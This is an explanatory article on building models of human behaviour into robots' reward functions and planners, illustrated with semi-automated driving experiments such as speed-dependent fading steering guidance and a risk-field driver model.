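# Building models of human behaviour into a robot's learning algorithms and reward functions

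## Why a robot's objective might need a model of the person

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working among people, such as cars in traffic, robot arms that hand over objects, and assistance systems that steer while a driver supervises. These machines usually choose their actions with a program that searches for the highest score under a numerical objective. People affect that score, and they also respond to the machine. Some engineers therefore supply the robot with a human model, a mathematical description of how a person perceives, decides or acts that the robot can compute with. A human model of a driver is called a driver model.

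People also change their behaviour as they get used to a machine. A driver whose car keeps itself in lane may start to read messages, and the lost attention can reduce safety by as much as the steering assistance improved it. To address this, researchers have proposed putting a description of the driver's habits, limits and likely changes into the car's objective, planner or learning rule.

### A driver, a car and a score

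A semi-automated vehicle steers or controls its speed while the driver remains responsible. About 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 could do both at once under a driver's supervision, according to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026).

The state of the car, the road and the driver at each moment includes the car's position in the lane, its speed, the bend ahead and where the driver is looking. The car can take actions, such as turning the wheel two degrees to the left, and so can the driver. The change from one state to the next, called a state transition, depends on what both of them do.

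A reward function is a rule that gives a numerical score to states and actions. For example, engineers might deduct one point for every ten centimetres between the car and the lane centre, and half a point for every abrupt movement of the steering wheel. A car that is 30 centimetres off centre and jerks the wheel once then scores −3.5 for that moment. Engineers call these negative rewards costs. The car is programmed to maximise its total score over a stretch of time, so it may jerk the wheel slightly now to avoid a long drift later.

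A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Engineers can write the policy by hand or have the car compute it by planning ahead. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the car tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher total reward.

Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote this problem down for a robot and a person together. In the notation of Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, the robot's total is

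R(robot) = Σ r(x, u_R, u_H), with the sum running over time steps,

where x is the state, u_R the robot's action and u_H the person's action. The person has a reward function too, which may differ from the robot's, and neither side necessarily knows the other's. Because u_H sits inside the robot's own sum, the robot cannot work out its total without some assumption about what the person will do. Treating the person as a moving obstacle is one such assumption. Dragan argues that it makes for overcautious cars, which never manage to merge onto a highway or get stuck at four-way stops. Solving the full two-player game would be more faithful in principle, but the computation is intractable, the game can have many equilibria, and people do not make everyday decisions that way. Hence the interest in simpler human models.

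### When the driver changes

Behavioural adaptation is a change in a person's behaviour that comes from using or encountering an automated system. It is undesirable when it reduces the benefit the designers intended, but some of it is welcome. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study with 103 Tesla drivers, found reports of less aggressive driving with Autopilot engaged. It also found reports of overreliance, of drivers taking their eyes off the road, and of people using Autopilot in conditions it was not designed for.

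Older research on automation calls two forms of undesirable adaptation misuse and disuse. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. They defined disuse as neglecting or underusing automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Nodding off with driver assistance running is misuse, while switching off a helpful system because its steering is annoying is disuse.

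*Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (Melman, Beckers and Abbink, 2020) describes a loop that can arise when a car learns from its driver. The engineers choose a reward function for the driver and car as a joint system, and the car's algorithm adapts to what the driver does. The driver, feeling supported, takes more risks. The car responds with more support and gradually replaces the driver. The algorithm is then learning from behaviour it has altered. If the car later meets conditions outside its design, the driver who should take over may no longer be ready.

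A score for the joint performance of driver and car can hide changes in how much each contributes. Suppose the driver makes three quarters of the steering corrections in the first month and one quarter in the third, while the car stays equally close to the lane centre throughout. A reward function that counts only lane position gives both months the same score. Melman and colleagues note more generally that a predefined reward for the joint system does not necessarily distinguish the driver's contribution from the car's. They add that developers often train automation on data gathered in isolation, for instance by having it imitate ordinary driving. Such data don't show how a driver behaves once the automation is there.

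### The 2020 proposal

Melman and colleagues, who worked at Delft University of Technology, with Melman also at Renault, proposed three remedies for use together.

Under the proposal, engineers would start with the mechanisms that govern ordinary driving and build them into the car's algorithm and reward function. The Delft group works from bounded rationality, the view that drivers keep their performance within acceptable limits rather than seeking the best possible. A car that constantly pulls towards a mathematically ideal line will annoy a driver who is content anywhere near the middle of the lane. For the reward function, the group suggests a model of perceived risk, which is the driver's subjective probability of a bad event multiplied by how bad the event would be.

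A model of ordinary driving doesn't capture how drivers change their behaviour when they get assistance, so the proposal also calls for models of this adaptation. Several theories in traffic psychology hold that drivers try to keep some quantity steady, such as the risk or difficulty they experience. If assistance makes the task easier, a driver can restore the old level by going faster, and the group had seen drivers speed up with steering assistance in one of its simulator experiments. A designer who expects this response can set up the assistance so that drivers no longer benefit from speeding.

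The remaining remedy is to design the interaction around the driver. Melman and colleagues favour haptic shared control, in which the driver and the car both apply forces to the steering wheel. The driver can feel how the car is steering and overrule it by pushing back, and so notices a disagreement at once, while it is still small enough to correct.

They need this last part because, they write, driver models and reward functions always simplify reality, so better models make misalignment less frequent and smaller but don't always prevent it. No risk model will fit every driver in every condition. They also report that the full combination outperformed partial versions on a test track and avoided undesirable behaviour in simulators. The short paper gives no figures for either result, so it is better read as a research programme than as a demonstration.

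### Where a human model can enter

Engineers can "include a model of the driver" in quite different ways. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) surveys the common uses, including imitating people, inferring their hidden states, predicting their responses, and testing robots in simulation. In a robot that plans or learns, the model can go in five main places.

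- A reward or cost term. The robot's score includes a quantity that stands for something in the person, such as perceived risk. A plan that would alarm the driver then scores worse, even if it is physically safe.
- The prediction of the person's response inside a planner. For each plan it considers, the robot computes what the person would do in reply, and scores the two together. Dragan describes a robot that hands over a mug. People tend to grab it in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they must twist an arm to put it down afterwards. A robot that predicts this can hold the mug so that the comfortable grip is also a good one for the shelf.
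- The inference of a hidden state, meaning something about a person that the robot cannot observe directly, such as attention or trust. The human model gives the probability of the observed behaviour under each possible state, and the robot raises its estimate of the states that fit.
- The rule that updates what the robot has learned. When a driver corrects the steering, the car has to settle how far that correction should shift its estimate of what the driver wants. The answer depends on how error-prone the human model takes people to be. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that assuming too much accuracy is particularly harmful.
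- The training partner, a simulated person with whom a robot practises while it learns its policy. In *Dual-Agent Multiple-Model Reinforcement Learning for Event-Triggered Human-Robot Co-Adaptation in Decoupled Task Spaces* (2026), the simulated person makes errors 20% of the time when working fast and 10% of the time when working slowly. The robot trains with this partner before it meets real users.

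How accurate the model must be depends on the task. Markkula and Dogar propose that modellers focus on the aspects of human behaviour that most affect the success of the interaction. They compare two kitchen robots. One helped to make tea, where it mattered how quickly the person could understand the robot's motion, and a model of human arm movement would have added nothing. The other passed dishes from a rack and needed a model of human arm movement to make the handovers smooth.

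### The noisily rational model

One formula recurs in almost all these places. The noisily rational model assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, but that people make mistakes:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the exponential for each available action by the sum of all the exponentials gives probabilities that add up to one. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

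Suppose a driver approaching a yellow light values stopping at 1 point and driving on at 0. With β = 1, the exponentials of these values are 2.72 and 1, so the driver stops with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The probability is 95% with β = 3 and 50% with β = 0. As β grows without limit, the driver becomes a perfect optimiser and always stops.

The formula came into robotics from econometrics, where it described choices among separate options (Bobu and Scobee, 2020, *LESS is More*). It also has a justification that fits the Delft group's picture of a driver who settles for good enough. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if we know only that a person's average reward is within a certain margin of the best possible, the noisily rational distribution is the one that makes the fewest further assumptions, and a wider margin means a lower β.

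A robot can estimate β while it watches a person. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that move among pedestrians, who may stop without warning to check a phone. In the yellow-light example, the car could start with equal odds on β = 3 and β = 0.1, which gives a 74% chance that the driver will stop. If the driver goes through instead, which had a probability of 5% under β = 3 and 48% under β = 0.1, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of β = 3 from 50% to 9%. The car then predicts a 56% chance of a stop at the next yellow light, and a cautious planner leaves more room.

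β cannot be estimated from choices unless the values are already known, because doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a reward function for calibration.

A more serious weakness is that the formula can never make a worse action more likely than a better one. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Participants in the laboratory built the stable tower in 75% of trials, despite its lower average. For any β of zero or more, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most 50%. Kwon and colleagues predicted the choices much better when they replaced the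 plain averages with values and probabilities distorted in the way behavioural economists have measured, which gives small probabilities too much weight.

The formula also leaves out how people adapt to the robot. With fixed values and a fixed β, it is a static human model, which assumes that a person responds to the robot the same way on the hundredth day as on the first. Re-estimating β lets the robot follow a change once it shows in behaviour, but the equation still does not represent how the robot's own conduct caused that change. A dynamic model lets the person's response change with experience. This matters in practice because, according to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), robots that plan with static models lose performance over repeated encounters as people learn to exploit or ignore a predictable machine.

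### What would count as evidence

To show that a human model reduces undesirable adaptation, an experiment should compare the same robot with and without the model. It should use real people, give them enough time to adapt, and measure the adaptation itself.

Markkula and Dogar recommend ablation, which means removing one component at a time to see what difference it makes. The cup-stacking study came close to this. After ten practice rounds with both, ten people each built a tower once with a robot that used the noisily rational model and once with one that used the risk-sensitive model. With the risk-sensitive model, they finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled less far. This is good evidence of how the human model affects work in a single session, but it doesn't show what the same people would have done a week later.

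The choice of comparison matters in road studies too. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a field study of cars that steer and control speed under supervision, raises the possibility that drivers filmed asleep in such cars might also have dozed off in ordinary ones, so the videos alone don't show that automation is to blame. Even a well-matched comparison with manual driving measures the effect of the assistance as a whole and can't isolate the effect of a model of the driver within it.

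A broad measure of behaviour can miss how people adapt to automation. Nkusi and colleagues had 45 people each make five simulated city drives over 9 to 13 days in a partially automated car that monitored their gaze. The share of time with eyes off the road stayed near 20%, but trust at the start of a drive rose between the first session and the last two. Single glances away from the road also seemed to lengthen, though the researchers did not test that trend statistically. Late in the fifth drive, the car failed without warning to react to a construction barrier, and three drivers hit it. Drivers who had earlier met situations that the car announced it could not handle reacted faster on average. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that a single session is not enough to capture adaptation, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), another study of partial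 automation, acknowledges the same limit in its own short experiment.

How much the length of a trial can matter is visible in a four-week study on real roads by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They lent 29 people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps speed, distance and lane position, and coded from video how often the drivers were busy with phones, food, grooming or the car's controls. An earlier report on the trial, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives the percentages of driving time:

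| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

The groups were small, and they differed in software version, training and distance driven. The rise in distraction with Pilot Assist was statistically clear in group B, but the uncertainty in group A was wide enough to include no change. Still, a trial of groups A and B that stopped after two weeks would have shown less distraction with Pilot Assist than without it.

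## Steering assistance that fades when the driver speeds

Part of the 2020 proposal grew out of a simulator experiment on haptic steering guidance, which applies forces to the steering wheel to help the driver stay in lane. Earlier experiments on such guidance had mostly held the car's speed constant, so drivers could not respond to the help by going faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, let drivers choose their own speed and also tested two redesigned versions of the guidance intended to discourage speeding.

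### Four drives on a narrow road

Twenty-four people drove a simulated car along 13.9 km of curved road. The car was 1.8 metres wide and the lane 2.2 metres, which left 20 centimetres on either side. Cones stood along both edges, and a red dot appeared on the screen whenever the car hit one. The experimenters asked people to drive as they normally would and to hit as few cones as possible, but gave no advice about speed. There was no other traffic, and drivers could take every bend except the last at full throttle.

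Each person drove the road in four conditions, and the order varied from person to person:

- Manual driving, with no guidance.
- Continuous guidance. The car predicts its position and heading 0.7 seconds ahead and turns the wheel towards the lane centre, with a force that grows with the predicted error.
- Fading guidance, which is identical to continuous guidance up to 125 km/h and then weakens until it vanishes at 130 km/h.
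- Band guidance, which does nothing while the predicted position is within 20 centimetres of the lane centre. Beyond that, it pushes the car back until the prediction is within 10 centimetres.

Before each measured drive, people practised for about six minutes. The experimenter explained how the guidance worked and made sure they felt it working. With fading guidance, that meant driving faster than 130 km/h at least once.

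| Average per drive | Manual | Continuous | Fading | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time above 125 km/h (%) | 9.8 | 23.8 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Time outside the lane (%) | 7.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Distance from lane centre (cm) | 8.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Self-reported workload (0–100) | 47.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 42.2 |

Continuous guidance raised the average speed by more than 7 km/h, while neither redesigned version raised it significantly. All three kinds of guidance roughly halved the time spent outside the lane. Drivers rated their workload on a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration. Their ratings fell by about a third with continuous and fading guidance, but the smaller drop with band guidance was not statistically significant. Band guidance was inactive for 84% of the driving time.

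The evidence is stronger for fading guidance than for band guidance. Drivers were significantly slower with fading guidance than with continuous guidance. With band guidance, their speed did not differ significantly from manual driving or from continuous guidance, so the band may have prevented speeding or only reduced it. Drivers also rated fading guidance at least as highly as the others, though the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant.

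Drivers with continuous guidance kept to their lane better at 113 km/h than they did unaided at 106 km/h, and they had more time before the car would cross a line. Melman and colleagues ask whether the extra speed did any harm, and answer that it becomes dangerous when the guidance can't handle a situation, such as a sensor failure or an obstacle, because the driver then has less time to react and any crash is more severe.

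To illustrate the danger, the researchers ended the road with a sharp bend that the car could not physically take at much more than 125 km/h. The two largest errors in that bend, 1.4 and 0.6 metres, both came from people driving with continuous guidance, one of whom had entered it at 135 km/h. But lane-keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so the experiment did not show that guidance made the bend more dangerous on average.

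### What the rule does to the driver's choice

The continuous guidance computes a steering force from the predicted errors in position and heading. The fading version multiplies this force by a factor that depends only on the speed v, in km/h:

- factor = 1, when v is below 125
- factor = (130 − v) / 5, when v is between 125 and 130
- factor = 0, when v is above 130

At 124 km/h the driver gets full guidance. Between 125 and 130 km/h, each extra kilometre per hour removes a fifth of the full guidance. At 127 km/h the factor is (130 − 127) / 5 = 0.6, so 60% of the guidance is left. At 131 km/h there is none, and the car handles exactly as it does in manual driving.

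Drivers can speed up and keep all the help with continuous guidance, but the fading version makes them give up guidance to go faster. On the 13.1 km of road that the researchers analysed, driving at a steady 131 km/h instead of 124 km/h saves 20 seconds, but the driver loses all of the guidance under the fading rule. Going by the averages in the table, losing the guidance means about twice as much time outside the lane and over 40% more workload. The effects are probably worse at 131 km/h, since the manual drives in the table were slower.

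Most drivers avoided losing the guidance without having to feel it fade again. Fourteen of the 24 never went above 125 km/h in the measured drive with fading guidance, and on average people spent about 95% of that drive below the threshold. The continuous and fading systems therefore behaved identically almost all the time, yet 18 of the 24 people drove faster with the continuous one. Melman and colleagues conclude that expecting to lose the guidance was enough to keep drivers' speed down. The comparison is clean by the standards of this field, because the same people drove the same car and only one component differed.

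Engineers designed this rule by hand and chose the range of 125 to 130 km/h after pilot tests. The car does not learn, maximise a reward or compute what the driver will do. The only human model was the designers' own expectation that people would give up some of the added safety by driving faster. In the terms of Dragan's equation, the designers changed the person's reward rather than the robot's, by making fast driving less attractive.

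A learning car could in principle choose the threshold itself, but it would need a model of how drivers respond to different thresholds, which an experiment with only one threshold can't supply. Melman and colleagues suggest two variants for later work. One puts the threshold close to the speed at which people drive unaided, so that nearly everyone has to choose between speed and help. The other fades the guidance over a much wider range of speeds, so that drivers can each choose their own compromise.

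One objection is that the rule removes the help when the car is going fastest, so a driver who speeds anyway must steer alone at 131 km/h. The researchers acknowledge that whether this would be acceptable in real traffic is legally and ethically debatable, and point out that lane-keeping systems on sale already have similar limits, such as not working above 200 km/h. Whether the rule improves safety overall depends on how many drivers it slows down and how much it increases the risk for those who still speed. The simulator results on slowing drivers down are encouraging, but they cover only one road, and the researchers did not measure the added risk.

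### What drivers might be holding constant

The designers' expectation came from homeostasis theories, in which drivers keep some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. The theories differ in which quantity drivers regulate. In Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, drivers regulate the risk they feel. Ray Fuller proposed that they maintain a level of task difficulty, which is close to mental effort. In 1938, James Gibson and Laurence Crooks had proposed that drivers try to stay in the middle of a "field of safe travel". Later researchers turned this idea into a safety margin measured in seconds, called time-to-line-crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver held the wheel still.

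Steering guidance lowers the risk and the effort and lengthens the margin, so any of these theories would explain why people speed up with it. They explain the fading rule equally well, since a driver who passes 130 km/h loses whatever benefit the guidance was providing.

Each theory also had a well-known experiment to support it. In the early 1960s, Taylor measured the skin response of 12 drivers on roads near London, because skin conducts electricity better when a person is tense. The response was about the same on slow, busy shopping streets and fast country roads. Fuller and colleagues showed people videos of a road at different speeds, and the faster the video, the more difficult they thought the driving would be. In Van Winsum and Godthelp's simulator experiment, drivers went up to 60% faster in gentler curves, while their smallest time-to-line-crossing rose by only 14%.

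Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018), in *What determines drivers' speed?*, pointed out that each of these experiments had done only half of the necessary test. If drivers use speed to hold a quantity constant, that quantity should barely change when they can choose their speed, but it should change clearly when they can't, because they can no longer control it. The second half is needed because some unrelated quantities, such as the number of coins in a driver's pocket, stay constant whether or not the driver chooses the speed. Taylor admitted that his result was consistent with skin response having nothing to do with the risk of driving.

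The 2018 study ran both tests on all three quantities. Another 24 people drove on lanes 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.6 metres wide, once at a fixed 90 km/h, once at a fixed 130 km/h and once at a speed they chose. Every 20 seconds they rated their effort from 0 to 10, while instruments recorded their skin response and the simulator computed time-to-line-crossing.

To compare such different measures, the researchers used a statistic of agreement called Kendall's W. It is 1 if the conditions rank in the same order for every driver, and 0 if the drivers' rankings have nothing in common. Their score for each measure was

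score = average W at fixed speeds − W at freely chosen speed

The average covers the effects of lane width at 90 km/h and at 130 km/h, and the difference between the two speeds. A quantity that drivers regulate perfectly would score 1, and random numbers would score about 0. For self-reported effort, the three values were 0.92, 0.96 and 0.69, which average 0.86. Subtracting the value at freely chosen speed, 0.80, gives a score of only 0.06.

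| Measure | Average W, fixed speeds | W, chosen speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin response (felt risk) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Self-reported effort | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Time-to-line-crossing (safety margin) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Steering reversals | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Drivers adapted their speed, averaging 92 km/h in the narrowest lane and 148 km/h in the widest, but none of the three theories' measures convincingly accounted for this. Skin response hardly changed with anything. Effort and safety margin changed strongly with lane width, but drivers who could choose their speed did not hold them constant. Their effort ratings still fell from 7.0 in the narrowest lane to 2.3 in the widest. They would have had to drive somewhere between 350 and 800 km/h in the widest lane to bring their safety margin down to its level in the narrowest.

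Steering reversals, which count how often the driver changes the direction of the wheel by more than two degrees, scored best of the twelve measures. Melman and colleagues suggest that drivers may regulate how busy their steering is. This idea is promising, but the evidence is weak so far, because steering reversals were only the best of many measures and the researchers had not set out to test them as a theory.

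A poor score for a measure doesn't refute the theory behind it. A simulator poses no real danger, so felt risk may have varied too little to detect, and gripping and turning the wheel may have disturbed the electrodes on people's hands. The effort ratings may have reflected how narrow the lane looked more than how hard the driving felt.

The 2017 experiment provides some further evidence against the strict versions of these theories. If drivers with continuous guidance had been keeping some quantity constant, they would have sped up until it returned to its level in manual driving. Instead, their workload stayed about a third lower than in manual driving. Their median time-to-line-crossing was 1.9 seconds, against 1.3 in manual driving, and they reversed the steering 0.51 times a second, against 0.73. The instruction to avoid cones may have held some of them back, and the guidance did some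 of the steering itself, but partial compensation fits these numbers better than full compensation.

### Why the remedy could work anyway

The fading rule assumes only that drivers value the guidance enough to stay below 125 km/h to keep it. This is a much weaker assumption than the theories make. Drivers may value the guidance because it lowers their risk, saves them effort or spares them the red dots. The rule takes away all three benefits together, so the designers didn't need to know which one mattered.

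This vagueness is a problem for anyone building a different system. An engineer cannot learn from the experiment where to put the threshold on another road, or whether fading the assistance would work if drivers liked it less. A car that must calculate a driver's perceived risk and use it in a cost function also needs a formula for that risk.

The rule may also have worked for a reason its designers did not intend. The experimenter had explained the threshold and made each driver cross it in practice, so some drivers may simply have taken 125 km/h as a speed limit. Melman and colleagues could not tell whether drivers consciously remembered the threshold or responded to the feel of the wheel without thinking about it. A further condition, in which the wheel buzzed at 125 km/h but the guidance stayed on, would help separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of losing the guidance.

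### Sport modes, and adaptation that mostly failed to appear

Drivers don't speed up in response to every change that makes a car livelier. Melman, Tapus and colleagues (2022), in *Do sport modes cause behavioral adaptation?*, had 31 Renault employees drive a real car around a test track with five combinations of settings, without telling them which one was active. The full sport mode made the accelerator more sensitive, amplified the engine sound, stiffened the suspension and altered the steering. Based on the literature, drivers might go faster because the car feels sportier, or they should slow down because it feels more dangerous, if they are holding risk constant.

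With sport mode on, the drivers' average rating of the car's sportiness rose from 2.3 to 4.0 out of 5, while their rating of danger did not change significantly. They pulled away faster from a standstill and accelerated harder out of bends, but they still took the bends at about 48 km/h.

*Towards Proactive Adaptive Vehicle Settings* (Melman, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes this study and a similar one in a simulator, concludes that sport modes do not cause speeding. This is slightly too strong. With the full sport mode, average speed on the track rose by 1.5 km/h, and the share of time above the 110 km/h limit, on the stretch where it applied, rose from 5.9% to 8.5%. Both differences are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the stricter 0.5% level that the researchers had adopted because they were making many comparisons. An experimenter also sat beside the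 drivers, and there were speed limit signs along the track, which may have kept them slower than they would have been alone.

Still, an effect that small shows designers that a plausible prediction about how people will adapt, even one backed by a respected theory, can be wrong or nearly irrelevant. Melman concludes that researchers should measure adaptation instead of predicting it from theories. The sport-mode study describes adaptation as "functional and opportunistic", meaning that drivers use an extra ability when it helps them do something they already wanted to do. The sport mode made it easier to accelerate, so drivers accelerated harder. This account also fits the steering experiment, where guidance made it easier to drive fast in a narrow lane until the fading rule made it harder again.

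Drivers also adapt in ways other than changing speed. In another experiment in the thesis, drivers approaching a narrow stretch of road could slow down, grip the wheel more tightly or do both. How much a driver slowed down was a poor predictor of how much that driver's grip tightened, so a study that records only speed can miss other adaptations. In the 2017 experiment, mental demand was lower with continuous guidance, but drivers might also have paid less attention to the road, which the researchers did not measure.

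### Longer exposure and real roads

People in the 2017 experiment spent about 13 minutes with each kind of guidance, including practice. Melman and colleagues think it plausible that the speed difference would grow over weeks or months, as drivers come to trust the system. The difference could also be smaller on an ordinary road, because the narrow lane and the red dots made the benefit of the guidance very obvious, and people seem to adapt more to help that they notice. An earlier simulator study by Mars and colleagues, without the narrow lane or the dots, found no significant difference in speed between 12 people who drove with guidance and 12 who drove without it. But drivers' habitual speeds vary so much that comparing two such small groups could easily miss a difference of 7 km/h.

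Longer road studies have mostly looked at commercial systems that control speed as well as steering. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) lent cars to 40 drivers in the Boston area for about four weeks. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows for traffic ahead. In free-flowing traffic, the probability of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% when the car also kept itself centred in the lane. When drivers sped, they exceeded the limit by an average of 6.1 mph in manual driving and about 7 mph with either form of assistance.

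Drivers choose when to switch these systems on, and may do so when they already intend to drive fast, so these figures don't prove that the assistance causes the speeding. They do suggest that steering assistance adds very little to the effect of cruise control, which is a reason for caution in applying the Delft result to ordinary roads.

Other road data suggest the opposite. Varotto (2022) modelled what drivers did over the next ten seconds based on their current situation. With factors such as acceleration held constant, drivers were less likely to speed when adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were active, though not in every situation.

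Interviews help to explain how both patterns can occur. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports interviews with 60 Australian drivers, who had owned their current cars for an average of 2.3 years. One said they normally drove 10 km/h below the speed limit but set adaptive cruise control to the limit, so they drove faster with the system on without speeding. The same driver said their husband drove at about 120 km/h in 100 km/h zones, believing that the collision alarm and automatic braking would intervene. These are recollections, some second-hand, and the researchers did not record anyone's speed.

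None of these road studies tested guidance that fades as the car speeds up, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, has asked for related limits. After investigating two fatal collisions in 2024 that involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, the NTSB (2026) noted that drivers could set the car's cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. It asked Ford to choose speed tolerances that curb excessive speeding and reflect how complex the road and traffic are. It also called for federal guidelines that set a maximum speed for each automated system, based on what the system can handle.

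BlueCruise already has a fixed maximum speed, which ArcaMax reports as 80 mph (129 km/h). This falls within the Delft fading range. A fixed threshold like this would not prevent most of the speeding in the Boston study, where the gap between assisted and manual driving was widest on highways with a 55 mph limit. A driver doing 62 mph on one of those highways would still have full guidance under the Delft rule, which starts to reduce guidance only at 78 mph. To discourage that driver, the threshold would have to change with the posted limit.

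## A model of perceived risk used as the cost function

The fading guidance needed no formula for the driver's risk, but a car that chooses its own speed and path around bends, parked vans and oncoming traffic needs a number for the risk in each situation. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) proposed a formula for this number in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*. Their Driver's Risk Field is a map of the road ahead, with high values where the driver believes the car could soon be. To estimate perceived risk, a computer multiplies each value by the danger of whatever is at that point and adds up the products.

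The formula quantifies Näätänen and Summala's 1976 theory that drivers act to reduce perceived risk only when it rises above a personal threshold. In homeostasis theories, drivers also respond when perceived risk is too low.

### How the field is built

The shape of the field comes from a simulator experiment by Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, reported in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* Eight people drove along a straight road at a fixed speed while identical obstacles appeared at 77 different positions in front of them. The researchers recorded how sharply each driver steered and how much steering they thought was necessary. Because the obstacles were equally bad to hit, differences in response should reflect how likely the drivers thought a collision was.

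Only seven of the 77 obstacle positions were in the car's path, but all eight people also steered to avoid obstacles beyond the width of the car. In *Driver's risk field*, a doctoral thesis on the model, Kolekar (2021) attributes this to drivers allowing for errors in their own perception and steering. People reaching for a small target slow their arm for a similar reason.

The 2020 model extends the field to other speeds and to bends, in five steps:

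1. Predict the path. If the steering angle δ and the speed v stay the same, the car will follow an arc of radius R = L / tan(δ), where L is the distance between the axles. The prediction covers the next t_la seconds, the look-ahead time, so the path is v·t_la metres long.
2. Set the height of the field along the path: a(s) = p(s − v·t_la)². Here s is the distance along the path, and p controls the steepness. The field is highest at the car and falls to zero at the end of the path.
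3. Set the width: σ = (m + k|δ|)s + c. The field gets wider with distance and with steering angle. The constant k can differ between the inside and the outside of a bend.
4. Give the field a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cross-section. At a sideways distance d from the path, its value is z = a(s)·exp(−d² / 2σ²).
5. Lay a grid over the road, give each grid point a cost for being there, and compute the total risk: C = Σ cost × z.

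Kolekar and colleagues fitted the values p = 0.0064, t_la = 3.5 seconds, m = 0.001 and c = 0.5 metres to one driver. With these values, the height of the field 20 metres ahead is 0.0064 × (20 − 35)² = 1.44 at a speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h). At twice the speed, it is 0.0064 × (20 − 70)² = 16, about 11 times as high.

Suppose the car drives straight along the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. The lane boundary is 1.75 metres from the path, and the field's width σ at 20 metres is 0.52 metres. The fitted model assigns a cost of 0 to the car's own lane, 500 to the ground outside it and 2,500 to another car.

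| 20 metres ahead | 36 km/h | 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the field | 1.44 | 16 |
| Risk from one grid point of open ground at the lane boundary | 2.5 | 28 |
| Risk from the same point with a parked car on it | 12.5 | 139 |

The field also reaches twice as far at the higher speed, so objects between 35 and 70 metres away start to add to the total. A driver can reduce the total by slowing down or steering away from whatever is causing it.

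The field's values can be greater than one and their sum grows with speed, so they are not strictly probabilities, although Kolekar and colleagues describe the field as the driver's belief about probability. The total has no natural unit and is meaningful only when compared with a threshold on the same scale.

In a bend, the fitted field widens only on the outside, where k is 1.38 (it is 0 on the inside). When the front wheels turn by 0.02 radians, or about one degree, the outer width at 20 metres grows from 0.52 to 1.07 metres. This puts more of the field over the ground outside the bend, so the simulated car slows down and cuts the corner, as people do.

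### Good enough instead of best

The controller that Kolekar and colleagues attached to the field keeps the risk below a threshold rather than minimising it. This is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a solution that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

The controller has two settings for each driver: a risk threshold and the speed the driver would choose on an open, straight road. At every time step, it compares the current risk and speed with these settings.

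- While the risk is below the threshold, the car moves towards the desired speed and steers only to stay pointed along the road.
- If the risk is too high and the car is still slower than desired, the controller looks for a steering angle that would bring the risk back to the threshold. If there is one, the car steers by just that much and keeps accelerating.
- If steering alone isn't enough, the car takes the least risky steering angle and slows down. It does the same when both risk and speed are too high.

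An ordinary reward maximiser whose reward depends on the distance from the lane centre can always increase its reward by moving an off-centre car back. The risk-based controller leaves the car where it is if the total risk there is acceptable. Kolekar and colleagues deliberately avoided using the least risky steering angle when a smaller correction would do, because that angle would always have returned the car to the lane centre.

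This matters for haptic guidance, because a driver can feel every correction. *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) describes an earlier system that gave more help the further the car was from the centreline. That system increased the opposing forces between driver and car and did not allow for satisficing.

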